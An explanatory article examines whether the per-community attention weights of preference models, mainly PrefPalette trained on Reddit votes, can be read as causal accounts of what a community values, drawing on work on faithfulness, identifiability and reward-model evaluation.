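# Group-specific attention weights in preference models, and whether they are causal explanations

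## Preference models, features and the claims a weight can make

A preference model is a program, usually a neural network, that scores texts so that the ones people prefer get higher scores. When developers use the scores to train another model, such as a chatbot, they call the preference model a reward model. Some recent preference models also produce a set of weights for each group of people over named properties of a text, such as verbosity, sarcasm or empathy. Researchers read those weights as an account of what the group values.

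Separate weights let a preference model account for groups that rank the same replies differently. Suppose someone asks why Roman concrete has lasted so long. One reply is a single line saying that the Romans mixed in volcanic ash. The other takes six paragraphs, cites its sources and explains what specialists still dispute. The long reply would probably get more votes on r/AskHistorians, a scholarly Reddit forum. The single line might well win on r/NoStupidQuestions, where people want a quick answer without embarrassment. If so, a model that gives each reply one fixed score has to rank the pair wrongly for one of the two forums.

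### Learning from comparisons

According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), developers mostly train on comparisons because people find it much easier to point to the better of two replies than to write down what makes a reply good. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Votes can stand in for annotators. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), the preference model used as the main example from here on, pairs Reddit comments and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred.

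The usual bridge from scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the long reply scores 2.0 and the short one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted probability that a reader picks the long reply is σ(1.5), or about 0.82. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change this probability, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reader's choice. In this example, it is 0.20 if the reader picked the long reply and 1.70 if the reader picked the short one. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over many thousands of pairs.

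### One score for everybody

The formula has no term for who is choosing. Suppose 90% of readers in one forum and 20% in another prefer the long reply, and both forums supply equally many comparisons. In the pooled data, 55% of the choices favour the long reply, so the best-fitting single Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.2 higher than the short one. The model's prediction of 55% describes neither forum. Separate models for each forum would give a gap of 2.2 in favour of the long reply in the first and 1.4 in favour of the short reply in the second.

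According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), the single model treats differences between users as noise around one agreed ranking. This is reasonable when people are trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, but it poorly describes two forums with different purposes.

Averaging also favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that divide people. Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem for the idealised case of unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any reply any score. In that case, Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers the reply to a randomly drawn alternative. For example, if 51 of a hundred readers rank three replies long, medium, short, and the other 49 rank them medium, short, long, then the long reply beats each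 rival by 51 to 49. But the medium reply gets the top score, because it wins 49% of its comparisons with the long reply and all of its comparisons with the short one, an average of 74.5% against 51% for the long reply. Many developers first reduce the labels for each pair to a majority verdict, which amounts to a different voting rule. Here it would put the long reply on top and remove from the data the fact that 49 readers ranked that reply last.

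### Features and attention weights

One solution is to let the score depend on the group. Training a separate model for each forum would do this, but it wouldn't indicate how the forums differ. Scoring through features is meant to indicate that. A feature is a named property of a response, such as formality or humour. The model represents how each feature shows up in the response, then combines these representations, weighting some more than others. Two forums can share the same features and differ only in the weights. Li and colleagues, who call features "attributes", use nineteen. Nine describe style and manner, such as verbosity, politeness and sarcasm, and ten come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values, such as tradition, achievement and security.

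Attention is a general method for computing weights of this kind. Chaudhari, Mithal and colleagues (2020), in *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models*, explain it using a regression technique from 1964, which predicts the value for a new case by averaging the values of known cases, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. Attention replaces the relevance rule that the statistician fixes in advance with one that the network learns.

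The network first compares a representation of the case at hand (the query) with a representation of each item (its key) and produces a raw score for each item. A function, usually the softmax, then turns the scores into weights. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Finally, the mechanism multiplies each item's value by its weight and adds up the products.

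Suppose the items are verbosity, sarcasm and empathy, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Feature | Raw score | e^(raw score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| Sarcasm | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Empathy | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The weights are never negative and add up to one, so they depend on one another. If the raw score for sarcasm rises from 1 to 2, the weight on verbosity falls from 0.67 to 0.47, even though verbosity's raw score has not changed.

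A feature's contribution to the sum also depends on its value, which is multiplied by the weight. If verbosity, sarcasm and empathy have values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, they contribute about 0.60, 0.02 and 0.04. Empathy contributes more than sarcasm even though its weight is little more than a third as large. In practice, each value is usually a long list of numbers rather than a single number, which makes contributions harder to read off.

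The network computes the weights from the input, so they differ from one reply to the next. Researchers describe a group by its group profile, which is the average of the weights over all the group's examples.

### Three claims in one sentence

Li and colleagues conclude from such a profile that r/AskHistorians "values verbosity". This could mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

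The narrowest reading is that the model's average attention weight on verbosity is high for r/AskHistorians. Checking this requires running the model on the forum's comments, averaging the weight, and specifying whether "high" is relative to other forums or to other features. Here both are true. Among the forums that Li and colleagues compare, r/AskHistorians has the highest weight on verbosity and r/NoStupidQuestions the lowest. Within r/AskHistorians, verbosity and stimulation have the highest weights, and security and power the lowest. None of this shows whether making the comments longer would change anything.

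The sentence "this community values verbosity" can also be a model-level causal claim, that changing the verbosity of a reply would change the score the model gives it. Or it can be a group-level causal claim, that changing the verbosity would change how people on the forum judge the reply. An ordinary reader surely reads it as the group-level claim.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers associations, or whether A and B occur together. The middle rung covers interventions, or whether changing A changes B. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, or whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. In their example, a researcher can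 predict from a layer's activity whether a chatbot will refuse. This shows that the information is present in the layer, but not that the layer produces the refusal, because something earlier in the network could drive both.

Both causal claims about verbosity are on the middle rung, so both require an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of a model or input, with the rest held fixed, to see what follows. The experimenter then has to observe the model's score for one claim and people for the other.

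### Evidence about the model

Comparing the average scores of long and short replies is not a reliable way to test the model-level claim. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the problem in *RATE*. They added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with a reward model. The opening letter should make no difference, but the averages made an opening vowel appear to lower the score, and more so the more errors they added, because the comparison also picked up the effect of the typing errors.

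Reber and colleagues have a language model rewrite each review so that only the feature in question changes, and then compare scores. Because the rewriter also corrects typing errors, they have it rewrite the new version to restore the original feature, and compare the two rewrites, neither of which has the errors. With this method, the apparent effect of the vowel shrank to about zero. Applied to leading reward models, it gave much smaller effects of length than plain averages did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of poor measurement. So even a strong association between verbosity and score is weak evidence that verbosity itself affects the model's score.

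Attention weights are a different kind of evidence because they come from inside the computation that produces the score. Using them to explain the score implies that it depends on the features in roughly the way the weights indicate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides two terms for judging such an explanation. It is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

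An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. A group profile in which historians like long answers matches what anyone would expect, but that match is not evidence that the weight is faithful.

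Jacovi and Goldberg are equally wary of the phrase "inherently interpretable", which researchers had already applied to attention, and hold that this claim needs testing like any other. They also think that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation simpler than the model will fail on some inputs, and that researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights are faithful enough. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, treat inspecting weights as a good source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening.

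The requirement that an explanation "accurately reflects how the model reached its output" is hard to check as worded. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with two conditions, defined for a chosen set of interventions and a tolerance. The first, agreement, requires the explanation to predict each intervention's effect on the output to within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, an explanation that implies removing verbosity will lower a score by 0.6 passes if the score falls by 0.5 and fails if it falls by 0.05. The second, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the altered states, because an input unlike anything in training may produce an odd score simply because it is unfamiliar.

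This definition is useful because it can be run as a test, but the result depends on the interventions chosen. Madsen and colleagues distinguish changes to the input from changes to a variable inside the network. For verbosity, the first means shortening the reply, and the second means altering the model's internal verbosity value while leaving the reply unchanged. The results can differ, since the length of a reply may affect the score by some route other than the verbosity feature. An attention weight alone is also hard to test for agreement, because a weight of 0.67 is a share and does not imply any particular fall in the score without a rule for turning shares into predictions.

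### Evidence about the people

Evidence for the group-level claim has to come from the group. The cleanest design would show members of r/AskHistorians the same answer at randomly chosen lengths and count their votes. Li and colleagues offer weaker evidence, a correlation between a comment's length in characters and its standing with the forum. It is 0.12 on r/AskHistorians and −0.06 on r/HighQualityGifs, where the model's weight on verbosity is low. The direction fits the profile. But a correlation of 0.12 corresponds to about 1.4% of the variation in votes, and longer answers by historians are presumably also better sourced, so the correlation may reflect sourcing rather than length. Li and colleagues caution that the learned features are a model's approximations from biased data, not objective truths.

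An intervention on the model also cannot replace one on people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares the choices of reward models with those of human judges, using a hundred questions that users had put to chatbots and pairs of answers generated to differ in a feature such as length, jargon or vagueness. The models favoured jargon and vagueness far more than the people did, and the paper's measure of the mismatch exceeded 50% for both. "Jargon raises the score" would be a true causal claim about such a model and a faithful explanation of its scores, but a badly misleading statement about what the human judges wanted.

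## How PrefPalette learns a weight profile for each community

Li and colleagues build PrefPalette in two stages. They first train nineteen small models, each of which rates a text on one feature, such as verbosity, sarcasm or empathy. They then train a preference model on Reddit votes, which uses attention to draw on the nineteen smaller models. The second stage produces the weight profile for r/AskHistorians, but the first stage determines what "verbosity" means in that profile.

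### Nineteen feature predictors

Reddit comments come with votes but without labels for features such as sarcasm or tradition, so Li and colleagues make their own labelled examples. For each feature, they draw 100 comments from each of 680 communities, and a large language model rewrites every comment at five levels of the feature. For example, one original comment from the forum r/technicallythetruth is a reply to a joke about a symptom. In the least supportive version, the commenter scolds people for laughing. In the middle version, the commenter remarks that the symptom is common, and in the most supportive one, the commenter warmly thanks the poster for bringing it up.

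Five versions of a comment make ten pairs, and the rewriting instructions determine which text in each pair should have more of the feature. That gives 340,000 rewrites and 680,000 pairs for each feature. Li and colleagues train a predictor, a one-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.2, on these pairs to pick the text with more of the feature. Because two rewrites of one comment share a topic, the predictor can't use topic to tell them apart. It could if it were trained on real comments, since a sarcastic comment and a sincere one usually differ in topic too. The predictors choose correctly on at least 98.4% of held-out pairs, although those pairs are also rewrites and not ordinary comments.

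The preference model receives the predictor's hidden state, the internal numbers (3,200 of them, in Li and colleagues' description) from which the predictor computes its rating, rather than the rating itself. A hidden state can carry much more information than "this comment is quite verbose". Li and colleagues also built a simpler variant, PrefPalette-Score, that passes on only a rating for each feature. Comparing the two versions can show how much the extra information helps.

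### From nineteen features to one score

The preference model reads a post and a comment together and forms a hidden state of its own for their content. It then computes a raw score for each feature i:

e_i = w₃ᵀ tanh(W₁h_i + W₂h_content + b₁) + b₂

Here h_i is the hidden state from the predictor for feature i, and h_content is the hidden state for the content. W₁ and W₂ are square matrices of learned numbers that transform these two hidden states. Tanh maps each entry of their sum to between −1 and 1, and w₃, a learned list of numbers, reduces the result to a single number. b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. A softmax then converts the nineteen raw scores into the attention weights, α₁ to α₁₉.

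The tanh lets the content change the features' relative weights. Without it, the content term would add the same amount to all nineteen raw scores, and the softmax would cancel that amount because it depends only on the differences between scores. (The softmax does cancel b₂, for the same reason.) In a toy version, every hidden state is a single number, W₁ and W₂ are 1, w₃ is 2 and the constants are 0. Verbosity has a hidden state of 1 and sarcasm has a hidden state of 0. If the content state is 0, the raw scores are 1.52 and 0, and verbosity gets 82% of the weight. If the content state is 2, the raw scores are 1.99 and 1.93, and verbosity gets only 52%, even though neither feature has changed.

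All nineteen features share the same W₁, W₂ and w₃. W₁ and W₂ are 3,200 by 3,200 tables that together hold about 20 million learned numbers, so a profile of nineteen averages is a very short summary of what the attention mechanism computes.

The remaining steps are simpler:

h_features = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α₁₉h₁₉

h_combined = h_content + γ h_features

score = w_pᵀ h_combined + b_p

The factor γ sets how strongly the weighted features count relative to the content. It starts at 0.5, and training adjusts it. The model uses the list w_p to turn the combined hidden state into a score. Training reduces the Bradley–Terry penalty described earlier.

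This penalty depends only on votes, so training adjusts the weights in whatever way helps predict which comment got more upvotes. No part of the penalty rewards the model for weighting features as a community would, so any resemblance between a group's profile and what the group cares about can only be a by-product.

If training on votes also updates the nineteen predictors, the labels on their hidden states become less certain. The hidden state labelled "verbosity", for example, could drift from what its predictor learned from the rewrites towards anything that helps to predict votes. Freezing the predictors in the second stage would prevent this. In the appendix with the formulas, Li and colleagues list W₁, W₂, w₃ and γ as learned, but they don't state there whether the predictors are frozen.

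### Training the model to do without its features

Scoring a comment this way means running nineteen predictors of a billion parameters each, besides the preference model itself. Li and colleagues wanted a model that could drop the predictors once training was over. They therefore skip the features at random during training, with a probability that depends on the training step t and the total number of steps T:

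p(t) = min(0.8, t / (0.75T))

With T at 100,000, the probability of dropping the features rises steadily from 0 to 0.8 at step 60,000 and stays there. The model therefore receives the features only 20% of the time during the last 40% of training, and about 44% of the time over the whole run. When it does not receive them, the score depends on h_content alone.

The schedule saves a great deal of computing but makes a profile somewhat less meaningful. Because the content network has to learn to predict votes without the features, it will probably pick up the same information about length or tone that they supply. A model running without its predictors also has no attention weights, so a profile can describe only the scores that PrefPalette produces with the predictors switched on.

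### Where the community comes in

None of these formulas has a symbol for the community. PrefPalette produces a community's weight vector only afterwards, by averaging the weights for individual comments. *Attention-based Preference Modeling*, a web page that summarises the method, can mislead on this point because it gives each community c its own weight vector, w_c.

A community could still influence the weights in two ways. Li and colleagues could train a separate model for each community, with its own W₁, W₂ and w₃, or train one model on data from all communities and have it infer the community from the text, which might include the forum's name.

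The indirect evidence is mixed on whether PrefPalette trains one pooled model or a separate model for each community. In *ValueScope* (2024), Park, Li and colleagues trained a separate preference model for each community. PrefPalette comes from an overlapping team and follows the same data procedure. Li and colleagues build comment pairs within each community, with 10,000 in each and about 6.8 million in all. The length of training, however, suggests one pooled model. At 128 pairs a step, 100,000 steps cover 12.8 million pairs. That is nearly two passes through the pooled data, or 1,280 passes through a single community's pairs, which would be a very odd way to train. Neither figure matches the three passes that Li and colleagues report for their accuracy results.

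The meaning of a weight profile depends on whether PrefPalette uses one pooled model or a separate model for each community. A pooled model that sees only the text would give a comment the same weights on r/AskHistorians as on r/RoastMe, so the two profiles could differ only because people write different comments in the two places. Separate models could also weight the same comment differently, which is closer to what "this community values verbosity" suggests. Even then, Li and colleagues average each community's weights over that community's own comments, so the profiles mix differences in writing with differences in weighting. Running the same comments through both models would separate the two.

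### How well it predicts votes

Li and colleagues test PrefPalette on 45 communities by showing it two comments at a time and checking whether it gives a higher score to the one with more upvotes. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five communities and the average over all 45. Dialog-RPT is an older model built on GPT-2 and trained on 133 million items of Reddit data.

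| Community | GPT-4o | Dialog-RPT | ValueScope | PrefPalette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 66.8 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 91.6 |
| r/confession | 59.1 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| r/ProgrammerHumor | 55.6 | 68.0 | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| r/unpopularopinion | 56.4 | 65.9 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| r/NoStupidQuestions | 61.3 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 69.4 |
| Average of 45 | 57.9 | 80.9 | 83.7 | 84.9 |

Li and colleagues report a 46.6% improvement over GPT-4o. This is a relative figure. PrefPalette averages 84.9% and GPT-4o 57.9%, a difference of 27 percentage points. Features account for little of that gain. Dialog-RPT, which has no named features, scores 23 points higher than GPT-4o, and ValueScope scores another 2.8 points higher. PrefPalette adds the last 1.2 points to ValueScope's average of 83.7%, which Li and colleagues also get when they train their own model without features.

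That gain is small but probably real, since the averages vary by only about 0.3 points between training runs with different random seeds. Most of it comes from the hidden states, which are the hardest part of the model to interpret. PrefPalette-Score, which replaces the hidden states with readable ratings, averages 84.0%, 0.3 points above ValueScope. Using the full hidden states adds the other 0.9 points.

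GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was not trained on these communities' votes. An independent comparison by Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (*VASTU*, 2026) suggests that the lack of this training matters more than the model's age. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 communities, including r/AskHistorians, and asked models to tell comments in the top 5% of a community's scores from those in the bottom 70%. They report the chance that a model ranks a random comment from the top group above a random one from the bottom group, so 0.5 again means guessing.

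Given only the comment and a plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.58. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 0.53, and no prompt that Goyal and colleagues tried raised its score above 0.57. Gemma 3, an open model with only four billion parameters, scored 0.65 after training on the communities' votes, and the best text classifier they trained, ModernBERT, scored 0.74. The prompted models gave yes-or-no answers, which lowers their scores on a measure of ranking. But with plain prompts they also consistently rejected comments the communities liked, including more than 80% of those voted to the top. They especially missed in-jokes, casual humour and first-hand experience. GPT-4o is therefore a weak baseline for this task, and a newer general-purpose model would not necessarily be a strong one.

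On the same benchmark, one ModernBERT model trained on all 15 communities scored 0.73, while 15 separate models averaged 0.74. For logistic regression, a much simpler method, the gap was 0.04. A large enough network seems to infer most of what it needs about the community from the comment itself. So a model can predict votes almost equally well with or without separate weights for each group, and high accuracy doesn't establish that the group-specific part of a model contributes much to its predictions.

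Li and colleagues write that their gains are largest in communities with well-established norms, citing accuracies of 91.6% on r/AskHistorians and 91.8% on r/confession. But high accuracy doesn't imply a large gain. PrefPalette beats ValueScope by 1.1 points on r/AskHistorians, slightly less than its average margin, and by 1.7 on r/ProgrammerHumor. Dialog-RPT alone gets 89.0% on r/AskHistorians, so votes there are evidently easy to predict even without a breakdown into features.

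Accuracy also falls quickly with time. Li and colleagues trained the models on comments from 2022 and tested them on comments from January 2023. PrefPalette dropped from 84.9% to 69.3%, which roughly doubles its error rate. ValueScope dropped from 83.7% to 68.0% and Dialog-RPT from 80.9% to 56.2%. PrefPalette lost 15.6 points and ValueScope 15.7, so conditioning on features barely slowed the decline, although Li and colleagues conclude that it makes a preference model more robust to change. The results better support their other suggestion, that information about when people posted makes a model more robust. Park and colleagues had found that adding the post's title and the time to the comment significantly improved ValueScope's accuracy. If timing helps to predict votes, some of what these models learn is unrelated to a comment's quality.

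The models had probably learned patterns specific to the posts of 2022, since 45 communities are unlikely to have changed their tastes that much within weeks. Those patterns could affect the attention weights as well as the scores, and recomputing the profiles on the later comments would show whether they do.

### The published profiles

ValueScope also describes community norms, but it does so by changing the text. Park and colleagues had a language model rewrite a comment to change one feature, then compared the community preference model's scores for the two versions. In their example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the comment's formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and its predicted preference score from 2 to 5. Repeating this over many comments yields a curve relating the feature to predicted preference. In the politics communities, the curve for formality is nearly flat between neutral and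 formal comments and falls steeply as comments become more casual.

PrefPalette's profiles are easier to produce, because the model generates the weights when it scores a comment. They also contain less information, because one number per feature cannot show that a community dislikes casual comments but is indifferent between neutral and formal ones. Li and colleagues publish the features with the highest and lowest weights for six communities.

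| Community | Highest weights | Lowest weights |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | Verbosity, stimulation | Security, power |
| r/MaliciousCompliance | Sarcasm, directness | Assertiveness, power |
| r/RoastMe | Directness, sarcasm | Achievement, security |
| r/femalefashionadvice | Hedonism, tradition | Sarcasm, power |
| r/2meirl4meirl | Tradition, humour | Formality, assertiveness |
| r/dataisbeautiful | Stimulation, empathy | Security, achievement |

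Several of these weights look right. People on r/MaliciousCompliance tell stories about obeying a foolish order to the letter and watching it backfire, so the weight on sarcasm is unsurprising. On r/RoastMe, people post photographs of themselves and invite strangers to insult them. Li and colleagues connect the low weight on achievement and security there with research on ritual displays of vulnerability. They connect the weight on verbosity in r/AskHistorians with its demand for thorough, well-researched answers.

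Other entries are harder to explain. Tradition ranks first on r/2meirl4meirl, a forum for bleak, self-mocking memes, and empathy ranks second on r/dataisbeautiful, where people post charts. Li and colleagues also summarise their results as showing that support communities emphasise empathy. But in their published rankings, the support forum r/raisedbynarcissists stands out for supportiveness, which is a separate feature, while empathy is near the top on the chart forum. The familiar cases alone therefore make the profiles seem to match expectations better than they do.

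Rankings also don't show how far apart the weights are. The top feature could have half the total weight, or only slightly more weight than the lowest-ranked feature.

### Six examples and their feature scores

Li and colleagues include a figure comparing PrefPalette with ValueScope on six pairs of comments, two each from r/humor, r/confession and r/blackmirror, a forum about the television series. PrefPalette predicts the vote correctly in three of the pairs and ValueScope in the other three. For each pair, the figure lists the three most influential features and their scores.

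| Community | Feature scores in both of its examples |
|---|---|
| r/humor | Stimulation 7.80, empathy 7.67, humour 7.48 |
| r/confession | Stimulation 12.03, directness 8.89, hedonism 7.70 |
| r/blackmirror | Stimulation 17.51, humour 8.27, sarcasm 6.88 |

Both examples from each community have the same scores to two decimal places. PrefPalette computes its weights from the text, so two different pairs of comments are very unlikely to produce the same three numbers, especially in all three communities. The scores are almost certainly community averages. In each community, PrefPalette was right about one pair and wrong about the other. Because the scores are the same for both pairs, they cannot explain either result, although Li and colleagues present them as direct insight into the model's reasoning.

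Li and colleagues give no unit for the scores, but their size suggests that they are attention weights in per cent. If so, they can be compared with the 5.3% that each of the nineteen features would get under equal weighting. The top feature on r/humor would have about one and a half times that share, and the sixteen features outside the top three would still average 4.8%, so the model would be spreading its attention over nearly all the features. The gap between first and third place would be a third of a percentage point, small enough that another training run might reverse the order. The profile of r/blackmirror would be more distinct, with more than three times an equal share on stimulation.

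Stimulation ranks first in all three communities and in the top two on r/AskHistorians and r/dataisbeautiful. Li and colleagues infer that engaging content drives preferences regardless of context, but the attention mechanism may equally well favour the stimulation predictor's hidden state for reasons unrelated to readers. In either case, a feature that ranks high in such different communities reveals little about any one of them. Describing a community would require comparing its weight on stimulation with the weights for other communities.

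Li and colleagues' commentary also doesn't match their figure. They attribute the correct prediction on r/humor to the model's emphasis on humour and sarcasm, but in the figure humour ranks third, behind stimulation and empathy, and sarcasm is not in the top three. For r/confession, they credit empathy and supportiveness, but the figure shows stimulation, directness and hedonism.

The r/confession example is about someone who once stole from their grandmother's house. One reply asks whether they ever took her dentures, and the other tells people not to rub it in. According to the commentary, PrefPalette correctly chose the dentures reply as understanding and rejected the other as judgmental. This explanation, based on the community's empathy, sounds convincing, but the figure shows that voters preferred the reply about not rubbing it in and that PrefPalette correctly predicted their choice.

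## What an attention weight leaves out: sign, size and the rest of the model

PrefPalette scores two comments separately and predicts that voters will pick the one with the higher score. A feature can affect this prediction only by changing the gap between the two scores. The size of that change depends on the feature's attention weight and the quantity it multiplies, but a group profile includes only the weight.

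### From a weight to a contribution

PrefPalette's last step multiplies the combined hidden state by the scoring vector w_p. Since the combined state is a sum, the score is a sum too:

score = w_pᵀh_content + γ(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₁₉v₁₉) + b_p, where v_i = w_pᵀh_i

Here v_i, the feature's value, is the projection of its hidden state onto the scoring vector. This projection reduces 3,200 numbers to one. When γ is positive, a positive value raises the score and a negative value lowers it. A value of zero has no effect, however large the hidden state is.

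Subtracting the score of reply B from the score of reply A cancels b_p and leaves one term for the content and one for each feature. The feature's term is its contribution:

contribution of feature i = γ(α_i(A)v_i(A) − α_i(B)v_i(B))

If both replies get the same weights, this simplifies to γ times the weight times the difference in values. The table shows an invented case with three features and γ set to 1.

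| Feature | Weight | Value for A minus value for B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Sarcasm | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| Empathy | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |

The contributions add up to −0.24. If the two replies are equal on content, the model gives A a 44% chance of winning. Verbosity has the largest weight but contributes least, because the two replies are almost equally verbose. Sarcasm has half that weight but counts against A by ten times as much. A profile built from the weights in cases like this would put verbosity first.

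Large weights on small values also occur in real models. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that uses attention to combine information from the words in a text. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts very large weights on punctuation and on the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it applies to and found that these items contributed little. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors. Common words also contributed less because their vectors were shorter, while a word's frequency had almost no relation to its weight.

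Researchers now call such heavily weighted items attention sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measures them in models that process images and text. In most of the models with sinks, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the output, and removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction. In some layers of Gemma 4, however, the sinks had values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output greatly. The attention weights alone would not have distinguished these sinks from the ones that contributed little.

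These models weight words or patches of an image, whereas PrefPalette weights the hidden states of nineteen separately trained predictors. PrefPalette's training does nothing to make the values in those hidden states similar in size, so there is no reason to expect the weights to rank the hidden states by contribution.

### A weight has no sign

In PrefPalette, the sign of a feature's projection on w_p shows whether the feature raised or lowered a reply's score. Vector length would be the wrong measure because it is never negative, so it can't show this.

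Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often attention weights mislead because they have no sign. They removed the part of each input with the largest attention weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its prediction. If confidence rose, the part had counted against the prediction. This happened in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images. In one review, "good service" and "horrible garbage" pushed the model in opposite directions, but attention gave both positive weights. Multiplying the weights by vector length had the same flaw.

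When Liu and colleagues multiplied each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that weight rises, the failure rates fell to 2%, 3% and 6%. The exact rates are uncertain because removing parts of an input can itself confuse a model, although Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing them. In PrefPalette, the gradient of the score with respect to α_i, with the other weights held fixed, is γv_i, so weight times gradient is γα_iv_i, the feature's term in the score.

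A low weight on an attribute therefore doesn't mean that the community dislikes it. PrefPalette puts little weight on sarcasm in r/femalefashionadvice, but sarcastic comments don't necessarily score badly there. A forum where sarcasm reliably lowered a comment's score might well have a high weight on sarcasm, combined with negative contributions.

Li and colleagues check the profile of r/AskHistorians against votes. Four annotators compared 100 pairs of comments on each of three features. Their ratings for stimulation, which has a high weight, had a correlation of 0.10 with votes, and those for security and power, which have low weights, had correlations of −0.04 and −0.06. Li and colleagues treat the positive correlation as confirmation of the high weight, but the weight doesn't indicate whether the correlation should be positive or negative. A strong negative correlation would have fitted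 it equally well. With 100 pairs, sampling error is about 0.1, so none of the results is clearly different from zero.

### The same prediction from different weights

Suppose a second model gives verbosity, sarcasm and empathy weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, with value differences of 0.3, −2 and 0.6. The contributions are again 0.06, −0.6 and 0.3, so the prediction is the same. But empathy now has the largest weight and verbosity the smallest. If the two models made the same prediction for every pair of comments, no amount of voting data could distinguish between the two weight profiles.

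A real model has this freedom if the second stage of training also updates the feature predictors. The verbosity predictor can then triple its hidden state for every comment while the attention network cuts the weight on verbosity to a third. The attention network would have to learn to produce the new weights from the rescaled states, but it has about 20 million parameters to do this with.

Freezing the predictors prevents this but doesn't keep the values entirely constant, because training still adjusts the scoring vector w_p. The hidden states come from different predictors and may point in different directions, so a change in w_p could raise the values of one feature and lower those of another.

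Even when the values are fixed, a single comparison does not determine the weights. With the first model's value differences of 0.1, −2 and 3, weights of 0.10, 0.59 and 0.31 also give a total of −0.24. This time the contributions change as well, to 0.01, −1.18 and 0.93. The weights only have to add up to one and give the right total. With nineteen features, that leaves seventeen independent ways to shift them, as long as none becomes negative.

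*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studies the same problem in BERT. Attention weights are called identifiable if the output of the attention step determines them uniquely. Each of BERT's attention units computes a weighted sum of word vectors that have only 64 independent dimensions. In a text of more than 64 words, some of these vectors must therefore be combinations of others, so different weights can produce the same output. Requiring the weights to be positive and add up to one removes only one degree of freedom.

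PrefPalette's weights would normally be identifiable by this definition. The model combines only nineteen hidden states of 3,200 numbers each, so the weighted sum would determine the weights unless some hidden states were combinations of others. But the score uses only one number from that sum, its projection on w_p, and training compares only scores with votes.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, point out that Brunner and colleagues consider only how a model uses its weights, not how it generates them. An alternative set of weights matters only if the network could produce it. In PrefPalette, the same attention network has to produce the weights for every comment, so a change that preserves one prediction may worsen thousands of others. With frozen predictors and millions of comparisons, this constraint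 probably rules out many alternatives. Training the model several times and comparing the profiles would show how many remain in practice.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, propose a way to make the weights unique. They remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the rest "efficient attention". For the total in the example, this turns both (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.10, 0.59, 0.31) into (0.346, 0.447, 0.207), the weights closest to equal shares that still give −0.24. These weights are unique only because the method picks one solution by a fixed rule, and neither model computes them.

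Efficient attention can contain negative weights, although Naim and Asher also claim to prove that it never does. For example, when the values are 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 become about −0.09, 0.33 and 0.76, which give the same output and still add up to one.

### Each share depends on the other features

Because the weights add up to one, two communities could differ only in their raw scores for sarcasm and still have different weights on verbosity. For any one comment, the ratio between the weights on verbosity and empathy would be the same in both communities. But a profile averages the weights over many comments, and the ratio between those averages may differ between the communities.

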